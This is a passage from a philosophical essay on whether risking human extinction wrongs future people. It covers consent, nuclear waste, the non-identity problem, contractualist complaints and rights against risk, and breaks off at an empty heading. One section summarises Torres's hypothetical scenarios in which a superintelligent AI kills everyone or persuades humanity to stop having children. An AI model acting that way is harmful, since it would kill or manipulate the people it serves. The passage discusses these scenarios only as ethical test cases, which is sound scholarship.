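Approval afterwards is a poor substitute for consent even when everyone survives. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will wrongs her, even if she thanks him when she recovers. Extinction risk raises a further problem, as English's version of the savings principle did, because only people living in worlds where the gamble succeeded could ever judge it.

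Suppose later generations judge a gamble by how it turned out. If a gamble has a nine in ten chance of leaving survivors in ruins, later people would condemn it in nine outcomes out of ten. But if failure would kill everyone, the only later people able to judge the gamble would be those born after it succeeded, and they would all approve, whether the chance of failure was one in a thousand or nine in ten. A laboratory that relied on their approval would have no reason to make its project safer.

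Everyone born since July 1945 lives in a world where the first nuclear test did not ignite the atmosphere. Their relief at that outcome is not evidence that the people in charge acted well, given what they knew at the time.

However, later people need not judge by results. The taxi passengers could be furious with a driver who jumped the bridge without asking, even if he landed safely. Likewise, the people of 2500 could read the laboratory's records and conclude that it should not have taken the risk, even though they gained from it. This verdict would be fairer, but it would depend entirely on evidence the laboratory already has. Anyone can therefore make the same judgement now, while there is still time to act on it.

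### Nuclear waste and reversible choices

Nuclear waste raises a similar problem, since some of it will remain dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted. The reactors benefit the people who use their electricity, but much of the risk falls on people who will never benefit from them.

Some of the people who bear the risk are already alive. *Risky business* criticises the US Congress for choosing Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for spent fuel from reactors in most other states. Nevada had no reactor and did not want the waste, but its people could at least protest. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a looser radiation limit for more distant generations than for nearer ones. The people facing the looser limit would live thousands of years later, so they could not protest.

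Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, asks whether to spend billions on securing nuclear waste or on people's needs today, on the assumption that later generations will be better at dealing with the waste. Protecting one group can mean leaving the other in more danger. The US Department of Energy faced a similar problem in cleaning up after its nuclear weapons work, and the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA 1997) set out to design a method for weighing the needs of present and future generations. Paying future people for the risk does not avoid the difficulty because, as Ekeli notes, they cannot agree in advance on how much would be enough.

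Making nuclear waste storage reversible partly addresses future people's inability to consent to it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Deep Time* reports that several American groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, want spent fuel kept at the reactor sites in hardened stores where people can monitor and retrieve it. They want this partly because of the danger of moving the waste across the country, but retrievable storage also gives later people some control. People born in 2300 will not have agreed to the store, but they could repack the fuel, move it or bury it deeper. If they leave it where it is, their acceptance means something because they had other options.

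Keeping radioactive waste retrievable gives later generations some control over it, but somebody has to guard and repair the store for as long as it stays open, and a society that collapses may do neither. Sealing the waste deep underground leaves later people much less work but makes it harder for them to change the arrangement. The living cannot avoid choosing for later generations, because even keeping the waste retrievable gives them a job they did not ask for. No later decision can undo radiation doses that people have already received.

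Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, argues that justice to later generations requires preserving the resources that keep their choices open. Her example is a proposal to build one dam between France and England and another between Scotland and Norway. The dams would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas but slowly turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake. She does not treat all such commitments as equally bad, and she warns against assuming that doing nothing is safe.

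Some choices are reversible only in theory. In Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen's collection *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (2018), Lukas Meyer and colleagues consider a plan to cool the Earth by putting gases into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A later generation could stop, but the carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere, and the Earth might warm abruptly.

In all these cases there are still people who can respond, even if they are badly off. People living beside a leaking store can move away, and those who regret losing the North Sea can at least decide what to do with the lake. Extinction removes both the people who would decide and their options, so a rule about keeping choices open must apply before the risk is taken.

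Such a rule favours waiting in the laboratory's case. If the laboratory does not start the project this year, somebody can still start it in ten years, unless another disaster ends humanity first. If it starts and the project kills everyone, nobody can reconsider. A delay of twenty years would also let the girl vote on the risk, though the people of 2500 would still have no vote. The delay would harm patients who needed the medicines in the meantime, perhaps fatally, and some of them would vote against it.

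### Whether missing consent is a wrong in itself

Affecting people who do not exist yet without their consent is not wrong in itself. No delay could secure the agreement of everyone a lasting act will affect. People who establish a city or wipe out smallpox shape the lives of millions who never had a say, and so do people who decide against doing these things. If the lack of consent alone were a wrong, every long-lasting act would be wrong, and so would many failures to act, which cannot be right.

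The lack of consent from people not yet born can still matter, because to consent is to give up a claim. When the patient agrees to surgery, he gives up the claim he would otherwise have against anyone who cuts him open. People need consent only for acts that someone has a claim against. Those who wiped out smallpox did not need it from later generations, who had no claim to a world with smallpox in it. The laboratory, by contrast, puts the girl's life in danger, and once she is born she has a claim not to be killed. Nobody could give up that claim for her, so the laboratory must justify the risk in some other way. It cannot excuse itself by saying that it had no way to ask her, just as Smith's gunman could not defend himself by saying that his victim was asleep.

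According to Meyer and colleagues, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk on a person takes away safe options she would otherwise have had, and so reduces her control over her own life even if no harm follows. They reply that if every imposed risk did this, a well-qualified person would do something objectionable by applying for a job, since she makes the other applicants more likely to fail. They find the idea more convincing in serious cases, such as a family that can no longer live safely on its land because of climate change. But if the laboratory's project succeeds, the girl may have more options than before, and if it fails she loses her life, which her claim already covers.

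Living people may have a separate complaint. The laboratory could have sought their agreement, and going ahead without trying treats their answer as unimportant. The girl can make a similar complaint if the project could have waited until she was old enough to vote, but failing to ask the people of 2500 this year does not slight them. As with the girl, whether the laboratory needs a justification that the people of 2500 could accept depends on whether they have a claim against the risk. The girl's claim is easy to identify, because a disaster would kill her. If the same disaster means that the people of 2500 never exist, it is not obvious whose claim the laboratory would have to answer.

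## Whether extinction risk is imposed on people who may never exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a community choosing between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. Under the Risky Policy, people bury nuclear waste where no earthquake will happen for the next few centuries, though one could happen later, and they enjoy a somewhat higher standard of living for about a hundred years. The community chooses this policy. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people born after the release an incurable disease. The disease has no effect on them until it kills them at about the age of 40, and their lives are worth living.

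Most people's first reaction is that the community wronged those who died. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say how.

1. Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child.
2. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, practically nobody born under one policy would have been born under the other.
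3. So if the community had chosen the safe policy, the earthquake's victims would never have existed.
4. Their lives are short but worth living, so the Risky Policy did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. An act harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
6. So the Risky Policy harmed none of its victims.
7. If an act can wrong a person only by harming her or by exposing her to a risk of harm, the Risky Policy wronged none of them.

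Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, explains that a woman releases a different egg each month, so the child a couple conceives in July is a different person from the one they would have conceived in June. Even going for a walk can change which child a couple has. Because this biology is hard to dispute, most replies question what the argument assumes about harming and wronging people.

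### Kumar's answer

One response is to accept the argument and say that the community broke a duty with regard to later people, of the kind Hubin describes, but wronged none of them. Rahul Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, thinks this response concedes too much. People usually give the duties they owe one another priority over other considerations. If duties to the living are of this kind and duties with regard to later generations are not, anyone who opposes a climate policy because it would eliminate jobs can argue that the living come first.

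Kumar compares the community to a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The car hits nobody, but the driver wrongs both parent and child by putting them in danger. Kumar wants to say the same about the Risky Policy, even if the earthquake never happens.

Kumar relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The people in Scanlon's theory want to be able to justify their conduct to one another, whereas Gauthier's bargainers want to gain from cooperating. Nobody can know exactly whom a principle will affect, so Kumar compares what he calls standpoints, meaning the reasons that people in a certain situation typically have. People living near the waste, whoever they turn out to be, have a strong reason not to want to die at 40, even after allowing for how unlikely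 the earthquake is. The policy's only benefit is a somewhat higher standard of living for a century. Kumar concludes that people in the future could reasonably reject a principle permitting the policy.

Kumar argues that claims about risk never require knowing who the victims will be. A man who wants to know how likely he is to go bald before 50 has to find out what proportion of men like him do. In another of Kumar's examples, a couple learn that they should take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child might have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Judged by what they knew, they still put that child at risk, although they would have had a different child if they had waited.

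Parfit had anticipated an objection to answers like this. He imagined being someone whose mother had conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life, although she could easily have waited and had a child without it. He wrote that he would not regret her choice, and that if it had left him with a right nobody could fulfil, "I would waive this right." The earthquake's victims could say the same. Kumar agrees that they cannot wholly regret the policy, since they are glad to exist, but he thinks they can still blame the people who chose it for disregarding the interests of anyone who might be living near the waste.

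Kumar explains convincingly why the policy is wrong, but it is less clear that he explains why it wrongs a particular woman who dies of the disease. He gives her a complaint that anyone in her situation would have, and if the community had chosen the safe policy because of it, she would never have lived. He concedes that her blame would be less personal than blame often is. The philosopher David Boonin proposes that a solution to the non-identity problem must not be less plausible than the conclusion it avoids. Kumar replies that he has added nothing special for future people, since the same account explains why the speeding driver wrongs the parent and child. Someone who finds that account of the driver natural has some reason to extend it to future people, even if the result is a little strange.

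Later survivors, such as the boy born in 2090, raise the non-identity problem in its usual form. Kumar's answer applies to them too, because people living in 2090, whoever they are, have good reason not to want to live among ruins.

### People who exist only if the disaster does not happen

If a disaster next year kills everyone, the woman who might have lived in 2500 is in the opposite position from the boy. The table below shows what happens to each of three people if the laboratory starts its project, with a different disaster in each row.

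| Person | If the project succeeds | If the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| Girl born next year (everyone dies when she is six) | She lives a full life | She dies at six |
| Boy born in 2090 (some people survive) | He never exists | He lives among ruins |
| Woman of 2500 (everyone dies next year) | She lives a full life | She never exists |

The boy can at least point to something bad in his life and trace it to the laboratory, but the woman can't, because if she is alive to complain, the disaster has not happened. This suggests an argument that the laboratory imposes no risk on people who are never born.

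1. An act imposes a risk on a person only if it could lead to an outcome in which it harms her.
2. Never-born people exist only in outcomes where the disaster does not happen.
3. Nothing harms a person in an outcome in which she never exists.
4. So the disaster harms no never-born person in any outcome, and the laboratory imposes no risk on any of them.

One might object that an act can wrong people without harming them, as Smith's gunman wronged the sleeper although the chamber was empty. But the sleeper would have died if the cylinder had stopped at the bullet. The woman of 2500 faces no such risk, since there is no outcome in which the disaster kills her.

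Kumar's standpoints do not help either. The Risky Policy creates some chance that people living centuries from now will die young. But a disaster that wipes out humanity next year kills none of the people who live in 2500, so the risk to that group is zero. Kumar also leaves an interest in existing out of his standpoints. He says that if the community chose the Risky Policy and nobody ever lived near the waste, the choice would still have been wrong but would not have wronged anyone. That conclusion rests on the danger of an early death to people who might have lived there, and the laboratory's project creates no such danger for the woman of 2500.

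By definition, never-born people exist only if there is no disaster, but who they are also depends on whether the project starts. Starting it will affect when people conceive, just as choosing an energy policy would. If the laboratory cancels the project, the people alive in 2500 will almost certainly be different individuals from those who would have lived after a success. Cancelling would therefore ensure that the woman in the table never existed, rather than protect her. The people who would have lived if the laboratory had cancelled lose their chance of existing when the project starts, whether it succeeds or fails. So even someone who counts non-existence as a harm has trouble identifying particular people who would be safer without the project. They would have to speak of "whoever lives in 2500", a description that fits nobody after extinction.

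Most of the disagreement concerns whether never existing can be bad for a person. Finneron-Burns argues that it can't. According to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019), she holds that wronging people means failing to take their interests into account, and that people must exist to have interests. Nobody bears a burden when a couple decides not to have a child, because there is no child to bear it. She allows that people can wrong those who will exist later as well as those alive now.

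One reply treats not existing as equal in value to living a life that is neither good nor bad, so someone who is never born loses as much as someone whose good life becomes a neutral one. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this reply because it would leave a contractualist unable to settle on any principle. Almost every principle affects who is born, so whichever one people chose would keep someone out of existence, and that person would have a strong reason to reject it.

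Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea that Parfit developed in a posthumous paper. Parfit thought that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not *better* for her than never existing. One outcome can therefore be worse than another in one respect because it benefits people less, even if nobody in it is worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that the relevant interests are those of the person in the outcome where she exists and is glad to be alive. She therefore has a reason to reject a principle that would prevent that outcome.

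Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the case of a child whose life would contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no life. Most people think it would wrong the child to create her. If so, a burden can count even though it comes from being brought into existence, and it is hard to see why a benefit should be different. Finneron-Burns could answer that the suffering child will exist and be able to complain, whereas the happy child who is never conceived won't. That difference seems important in a theory about justifying conduct to people. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that none of their arguments would force a contractualist to change her mind, and claim only that contractualism leaves the question open.

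They avoid paralysis by giving the claims of existing people priority over claims to be brought into existence. This makes their view more plausible but limits what it can do for the people of 2500. Scanlon considers each individual's reasons separately and does not add them together. A trillion never-born people would therefore have no stronger claim than one of them, and a patient's claim to the new medicines might outweigh it.

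Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, it is not clear that a chance of never existing is a *risk* in the sense that matters to Fletcher. Suppose a man will leave his fortune to a stranger if he rolls a six. He gives her a one-in-six chance of becoming rich, but we would not say that he exposes her to a five-in-six risk of losing a fortune, or that she should compare this with the risks she imposes on him. Beard and Kaczmarek do call the failure to create happy people "a kind of harm", but they distinguish it from making anyone worse off. On the ordinary understanding of harm, people who are never born bear no risk. Extinction might still be wrong for reasons that do not depend on them.

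### Wrongs to the living and the value of humanity

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause suffering and death to people who already exist, and traumatise those who knew it was coming. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the reasons concerning pain, death and trauma, because the others do not give any individual person grounds to reject a principle. In her thesis, she says that extinction might be bad without being an injustice, since there would be nobody to whom it was unjust.

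On this view the laboratory's project is still very hard to justify, because it might kill everyone alive. The objection would be just as strong if humanity had been about to die out anyway, for example from universal infertility. If everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, Finneron-Burns would see nothing wrong in the extinction that followed.

Many people think the deaths are not all that matters about human extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come. Others say that humanity is itself valuable and that people ought to preserve it.

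Johann Frick takes the second approach in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. Someone who burns down an ancient forest destroys something valuable even if no person is worse off. On Frick's view, gambling with extinction can likewise be wrong even if no one in 2500 has a complaint about it.

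Frick rejects the idea that people should prolong humanity because there is reason to create as many happy lives as possible. He defends what the philosopher John Broome called the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He notes that most people see a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create someone merely because she would be happy. He also borrows Broome's example of road safety. The people saved by safer roads will have descendants whose total well-being is far greater than their own, yet nobody counts that well-being when judging whether the roads are worth building.

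Beard and Kaczmarek think planners leave out these descendants because nobody can predict how their lives will go. Planners who followed the intuition of neutrality would ignore the happy descendants but still count the few with miserable lives, and planners do not do this. Beard and Kaczmarek also point to a strange implication of neutrality. If miserable lives count against an outcome and happy lives do not count in its favour, then adding a large and mostly happy generation makes the world worse, because some of its members will be miserable. This would give people a reason to welcome extinction. Someone who accepts neutrality could still oppose extinction by appealing to the final value of humanity, if that value outweighed the misery.

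Views like Frick's also face objections. According to *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), if a theory values humanity in addition to people's lives, the two values will inevitably conflict. For example, humanity might survive only if every later generation were wretched, and a defender would have to say how much wretchedness its survival is worth. It is also unclear what would have to survive. *‘Humanity’* notes that philosophers use the word in many ways and do not seem to agree on what it means.

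### Torres on extinction caused by AI

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses AI scenarios to compare the main moral positions, though Torres is sceptical that AI threatens human survival. In one scenario, an AI improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, then kills everyone within a week by means nobody can understand. In another, it convinces people by argument that having children is wrong, and humanity disappears over about 120 years.

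Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process involving suffering or unwanted early death would be bad. Equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction could be bad. Further-loss views hold that the absence of people afterwards would be a further misfortune. Pro-extinctionist views hold that this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence.

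| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people choose freely and nobody suffers |
| Further-loss | Very bad for the same reasons, and worse because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Dying out is very bad, but the world afterwards is better | Very good, according to most supporters |

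Torres classes Scanlon's contractualism, as Finneron-Burns applies it, among the equivalence views. Frick's argument fits the further-loss views, although these also include theories he rejects, which value the total amount of happiness. The philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors write that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, and that the billions of painful deaths would be far less bad. Parfit makes a similar point when he compares killing 99 percent of humanity with killing everyone.

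Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still considers extinction by AI an almost unimaginable catastrophe. More than eight billion people would die. If they knew what was happening, they would also lose the comfort that victims of other disasters take from knowing that life will go on for others. An equivalence theorist can therefore say that extinction would be worse for its victims than a catastrophe that others survived. This added loss depends on how much warning people have. If an AI system killed everyone instantly and painlessly, an equivalence theorist's verdict would depend on whether death itself can harm the person who dies, which Epicureans deny.

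AI also makes the definition of humanity matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, an AI system that killed every human being and survived could count as humanity, in which case humanity would not be extinct. Torres notes that two people who say they want to avoid human extinction may therefore want quite different things. The definition also affects Frick's argument, because anyone who values humanity for its own sake has to decide whether such a machine would preserve anything they value. The people it killed would have the same complaint whether or not the machine survived.

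### People born before the disaster

Extinction would also kill people who are soon to be born, and they can complain in the ordinary way, like the child whom Ben's toys injure. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets it to explode in six years. It kills or maims dozens of five-year-olds who had not been conceived when he set the timer.

Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, points out that the example works only if setting the bomb did not affect which children were born. This is likely true for a girl born next year, whose parents may conceive her before the project changes anybody's plans. It is less likely for a boy born eight years after the project begins, because by then the project may have created jobs, moved families and influenced when his parents met. If he exists only because the laboratory went ahead, the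 non-identity problem seems to apply to him as well.

However, the disaster does not cause his birth. Once the project has begun, he can be born whether it later succeeds or fails. If it fails when he is two, he loses the rest of a life he would otherwise have had. If the staff could stop the project after he is born but carry on, they also endanger a child who already exists. Feinberg's bomber would have no better defence if he had held up traffic on his way to the kindergarten and so changed which children the town's couples conceived.

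Many victims of the disaster could be people born after the decision that risked it. Statistics Times' *world death and birth rate* (2025) puts births at about 132 million in 2025, using the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), and deaths at about 63 million a year. If the disaster came ten years after the decision, roughly 130 million births a year would add about 1.3 billion victims, less the relatively few who died of other causes first. Some 630 million people would die in the meantime, so if about eight billion were alive at the start, roughly one in seven victims would have been born after the decision. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the expected number of deaths among them is about 1.3 million. After twenty years, about 2.6 billion people would have been born since the decision.

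The actual numbers may be somewhat lower. Vedomosti's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) describes a study by American researchers who estimate that women now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, compared with the United Nations' figure of 2.25, and that world fertility fell below replacement level for the first time in 2026. National records can also differ from the projections. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* compares a United Nations projection of about 1,046,000 births in Turkey for 2026 with the 895,374 recorded in 2025. If world births were 10 percent lower than the United Nations projects, a ten-year gap would still add about 1.2 billion people. All of them would be ten or younger when the disaster came, so they would lose more years of life than almost any other victims.

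## Tests of fair risk that do not require reciprocity

Suppose the laboratory's staff find that the chance of killing everyone is one in a hundred, not one in a thousand. Suppose the benefits are also larger, and success will produce medicines that save 400 million living people who would otherwise die within a few years. If the project fails, all eight billion people die. Among the 7.6 billion who don't need the medicines, the expected number of deaths is 76 million, while the expected number of patients saved is 396 million. Someone who counted only people now alive and added up lives would tell the staff to go ahead.

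The risk is nonreciprocal on Fletcher's test, because none of those 7.6 billion people poses a comparable risk to the staff. But one can also judge the project without considering what people can do to one another, by asking whether the staff could justify it to each person it affects, whether it infringes anyone's rights, or how much good the world would lose if it failed.

### Justification to each person

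Scanlon's contractualism forbids the project if anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Rethink Priorities' report *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which compares the Against Malaria Foundation with projects to prevent extinction, explains reasonable rejection with one of Scanlon's examples. During the World Cup final, Jones, a technician, gets caught on exposed wires in the transmitter room and suffers very painful shocks. You can free him only by cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks you should free him.

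He reaches this result by restricting the reasons people can give. Someone can reject a principle only because of what it would do to an individual in a particular position, so nobody can object that a principle would lower the total amount of happiness. People also can't combine their reasons. Each viewer would lose ten minutes of football, and Jones can reasonably reject any principle that would leave him in agony to spare them that loss, however many people are watching.

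The number of people affected can still matter when each has the same amount at stake. Suppose you can save one stranger's life or the lives of two others. Scanlon argues that you should save the two. If you saved the one, or tossed a coin, you would be acting just as you would have if one of the two had not been there, and that person could complain.

You owe Jones a rescue even if he could never do anything for you. Future people's absence from the discussion does not matter either. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that in theories like Scanlon's the result does not depend on who takes part, so one person thinking it through is enough. A contractualist can therefore consider the girl's objections before she is born. In Rawls's later theory, however, the result can change with the beliefs of whoever counts as "we".

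This has a cost. The theory gives up Gauthier's answer to the sceptic, who may not care whether she can justify herself to others.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists disagree about how strong a person's complaint is when nobody knows who will suffer. Some judge it *ex ante*, by her prospects before the outcome. Others judge it *ex post*, by considering the people who would be harmed in each possible outcome, whoever they turn out to be. Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) illustrates the difference with a case from Norman Daniels. Bernard is dying and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five healthy people need one dose each as a vaccine. Without it, exactly one of them will catch the disease and die, but nobody knows which.

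| How one judges complaints | Bernard, if he gets no medicine | The five, if they get no vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Almost certain death | Five complaints, each about a one-in-five chance of death |
| After the outcome | One death | One death |
| After the outcome, if there is only a 60 percent chance that one of the five falls ill | One death | One death, discounted by 40 percent |

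Before the outcome, Bernard has by far the strongest complaint and should get the medicine. After the outcome, there is one death on each side, so the complaints are equal. This fits the view that it matters whether somebody dies, even if no one can say who.

The discount in the last row keeps the theory workable. Curran imagines a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on him. If his complaint had the full weight of a complaint against death, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

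Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Those who look at actual outcomes find it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create, while those who look only at expected outcomes end up with something close to cost-benefit analysis. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should still judge complaints after the outcome, because judging them beforehand has implications they would find very hard to accept.

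In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, not by risk that reflects people's ignorance. The laboratory's figure of 1 percent may mostly reflect what the staff don't know about their own system. If the design already settles whether the system will kill everyone, there may be no objective chance by which to discount anyone's complaint.

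When complaints are not discounted by the probability of harm, 7.6 billion healthy people can complain of death if the project goes ahead, and 400 million patients can if it does not. The stakes are equal, so the larger group's complaints prevail and the project is wrong. But it would be equally wrong if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. With the discount, a healthy person's complaint has a hundredth of the strength of a complaint of certain death, and a patient's has ninety-nine hundredths. If complaints cannot be added up, the patient's complaint prevails, even if she is the only patient in the world. The laboratory could then run a 1 percent risk of killing everyone to save one person.

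### Curran on catastrophic risk

In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), Curran shows that the same reasoning weakens the case for reducing extinction risk. A philanthropist, Arthur, could pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives in expectation.

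If each citizen faced a separate risk, Arthur could reasonably expect about 100 of them to die without the research and 50 with it. He could then tell the ten patients that he let them die to save 50 others. But the citizens' risks are linked, so either nobody dies or all 100 million do. Each citizen therefore has a complaint of death discounted by 99.99995 percent, which is far weaker than any patient's. Adding up the complaints before discounting them would again give the equivalent of 50 deaths, but contractualists don't allow complaints to be added together.

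Some philosophers allow lesser complaints to add up if they are serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. For example, they would save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one from death. To decide what is relevant, Curran adapts an idea of Alex Voorhoeve's and asks whether someone may refuse to bear the lesser harm to spare another person the greater one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but most people think he must take it. Curran infers that a tiny risk of death is not relevant to an almost certain death, so even 100 million such risks cannot outweigh the claims of the ten patients facing almost certain death.

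One could try to avoid this by deciding which complaints are relevant before discounting them. A complaint of death is always relevant to another complaint of death, so Arthur could add up the citizens' complaints. But this would again let the islander stop the flights, because the passengers' convenience is not relevant to his death.

Curran argues that future people's complaints are weak because most of what anyone can do now makes little difference to the chance of a disaster far in the future. She assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaint as people alive now, so her argument does not depend on the non-identity problem. It also does not depend on the danger being small to begin with.

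Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, accepts that the argument can look like a refutation of contractualism. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can either remove the danger or cure one sick man, Donald. The expected number of deaths from the volcano is 5,000, but the argument favours curing Donald because either everyone in the city will die or no one will. Curran replies that a government can justify a programme of precautions against natural disasters. Some disaster will eventually happen, so the programme as a whole will probably save lives, even if no single precaution is likely to.

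Extinction can happen only once, which makes it harder to speak of a programme. But a contractualist can give a similar answer about principles, which are what people accept or reject in Scanlon's theory. A principle that let a laboratory run a 1 percent risk of extinction whenever somebody's life depended on it would apply again and again, because there is always another patient. If laboratories ran a hundred such projects, the chance that one of them killed everyone would be about 63 percent. Whoever is alive at the time has a strong complaint against that principle, without the 99 percent discount. This seems to me the best answer to Curran, though it works less well against a principle for rare cases with enormous benefits.

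The size of the risk also matters. Cancelling the project would remove the whole 1 percent risk, so each healthy person's complaint is 20,000 times stronger than a citizen's complaint in Arthur's case. If Harry had a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on the road, many people would let him stay where he was. Complaints about a 1 percent risk may therefore be relevant to a death, and if so they can add up. Together they would rule out risking everyone's life to save one patient, or even 50 million, but not to save 400 million, because the patients' combined complaints would then be stronger.

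A contractualist who still wants to forbid the project could say that Arthur's choice is about whom to help, whereas the laboratory would create a danger. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. If people have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to rescue them, the complaints of the healthy might outweigh those of the patients after all. Contractualists would have to say how much stronger a complaint about being endangered is, which they cannot work out by comparing losses alone.

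Contractualism protects people who will soon be born only if their complaints belong to positions rather than to particular individuals. Rethink Priorities notes that any given future person has only a minute chance of existing, and infers that her claim to help is minute too. That would apply to a girl who has not yet been conceived. Kumar's standpoints avoid this problem because somebody will almost certainly be six years old when the disaster comes. If some people live through the disaster, the standpoints cover later survivors in the same way. People who are never born get little or no protection. Finneron-Burns gives them no claims, while Beard and Kaczmarek give them claims that yield to those of the living and are not added together.

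### Rights against risk

A rights theorist would start from the girl's right not to have others seriously endanger her life. People don't earn such a right by being useful, so it suits future people. In their introduction, Düwell and colleagues say we can do things for future people but "cannot expect anything in return", and they base our duties on human rights instead. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that even people in the distant future have moral status now, as "expected persons", and so at least some rights now.

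It is hard to say how much risk the right forbids. A right against all risk would forbid making toast, as in Smith's example. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). According to Stockholm University, Judith Jarvis Thomson's solution is a threshold below which risks infringe nobody's rights. This threshold leads to the two problems described earlier, the revolver picked from a hundred thousand and the chemical in the river.

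Smith reports that David McCarthy responds by returning to the strict right and denying that it is always wrong to infringe a right. If you suddenly fall ill and the only drug that can save you belongs to someone else, you may take it without asking, although you infringe the owner's rights. McCarthy thinks that making toast likewise infringes the neighbour's rights but is permissible. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, since a wish for toast would be enough.

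McCarthy also has to explain why firing the revolver, which will almost certainly harm no one, is so much worse than making toast. He says that the gunman intends to impose a risk and the man with the toaster does not. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who fires the revolver because someone has promised him toast for doing so. This man has no wish to endanger anyone, yet he is hardly better than the first gunman.

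Smith's own solution is to measure risk by normalcy as well as by probability. Roughly, a toaster fire would be abnormal and have to be explained by a fault, whereas a revolver can stop at the loaded chamber without anything abnormal happening. On this approach, if the laboratory's staff know why their system should be safe, a disaster would mean that something had gone wrong. Otherwise, a disaster might need no more explanation than the gunshot.

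Holm also considers avoiding paralysis by allowing risky acts that infringe rights, provided the person responsible compensates the victims. He finds serious practical problems with both compensation and thresholds, and concludes in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that paralysis "seems fatal" to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

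The laboratory's project carries a 1 percent risk, which is 5,000 times the threshold of one in 500,000 that Smith uses for the sake of argument, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The project therefore infringes the rights of everyone it endangers. Whether 400 million lives could justify the infringement is a further question, but the staff would need a reason of that size, not just a benefit somewhat larger than the expected harm.

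If the laboratory divides its work into 10,000 steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, every step is below Smith's threshold. Together, the steps still carry almost the same 1 percent risk. A threshold for extinction risk must therefore apply to a whole course of action, and probably to the combined work of all laboratories.

Arguments for any particular threshold of acceptable risk tend to rely on reciprocity again. The obvious reason to accept the risk from a neighbour's toaster is that he accepts the risk from yours. People living in 2510 impose no risks on anyone alive now, so that reason does not justify endangering them. A rights theorist needs some other defence, perhaps that no one could live a normal life without imposing small risks on later people, who will have to do the same to their own successors.

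Rights protect soon-to-be-born people most firmly, and distance in time does not weaken that protection. The engineer's design, harmless until 2510, would infringe the rights of everyone alive in that year. Later survivors have a claim if they have a right to some minimum, such as enough food or a say in their government, because such a right does not depend on a comparison with the lives they would otherwise have had. Parfit's reply, that he would waive such a right, still has some force. Never-born people have no such claim. Even if expected persons have rights now, a right against danger does not help people whom the disaster could never endanger.

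### Adding up the value of the future

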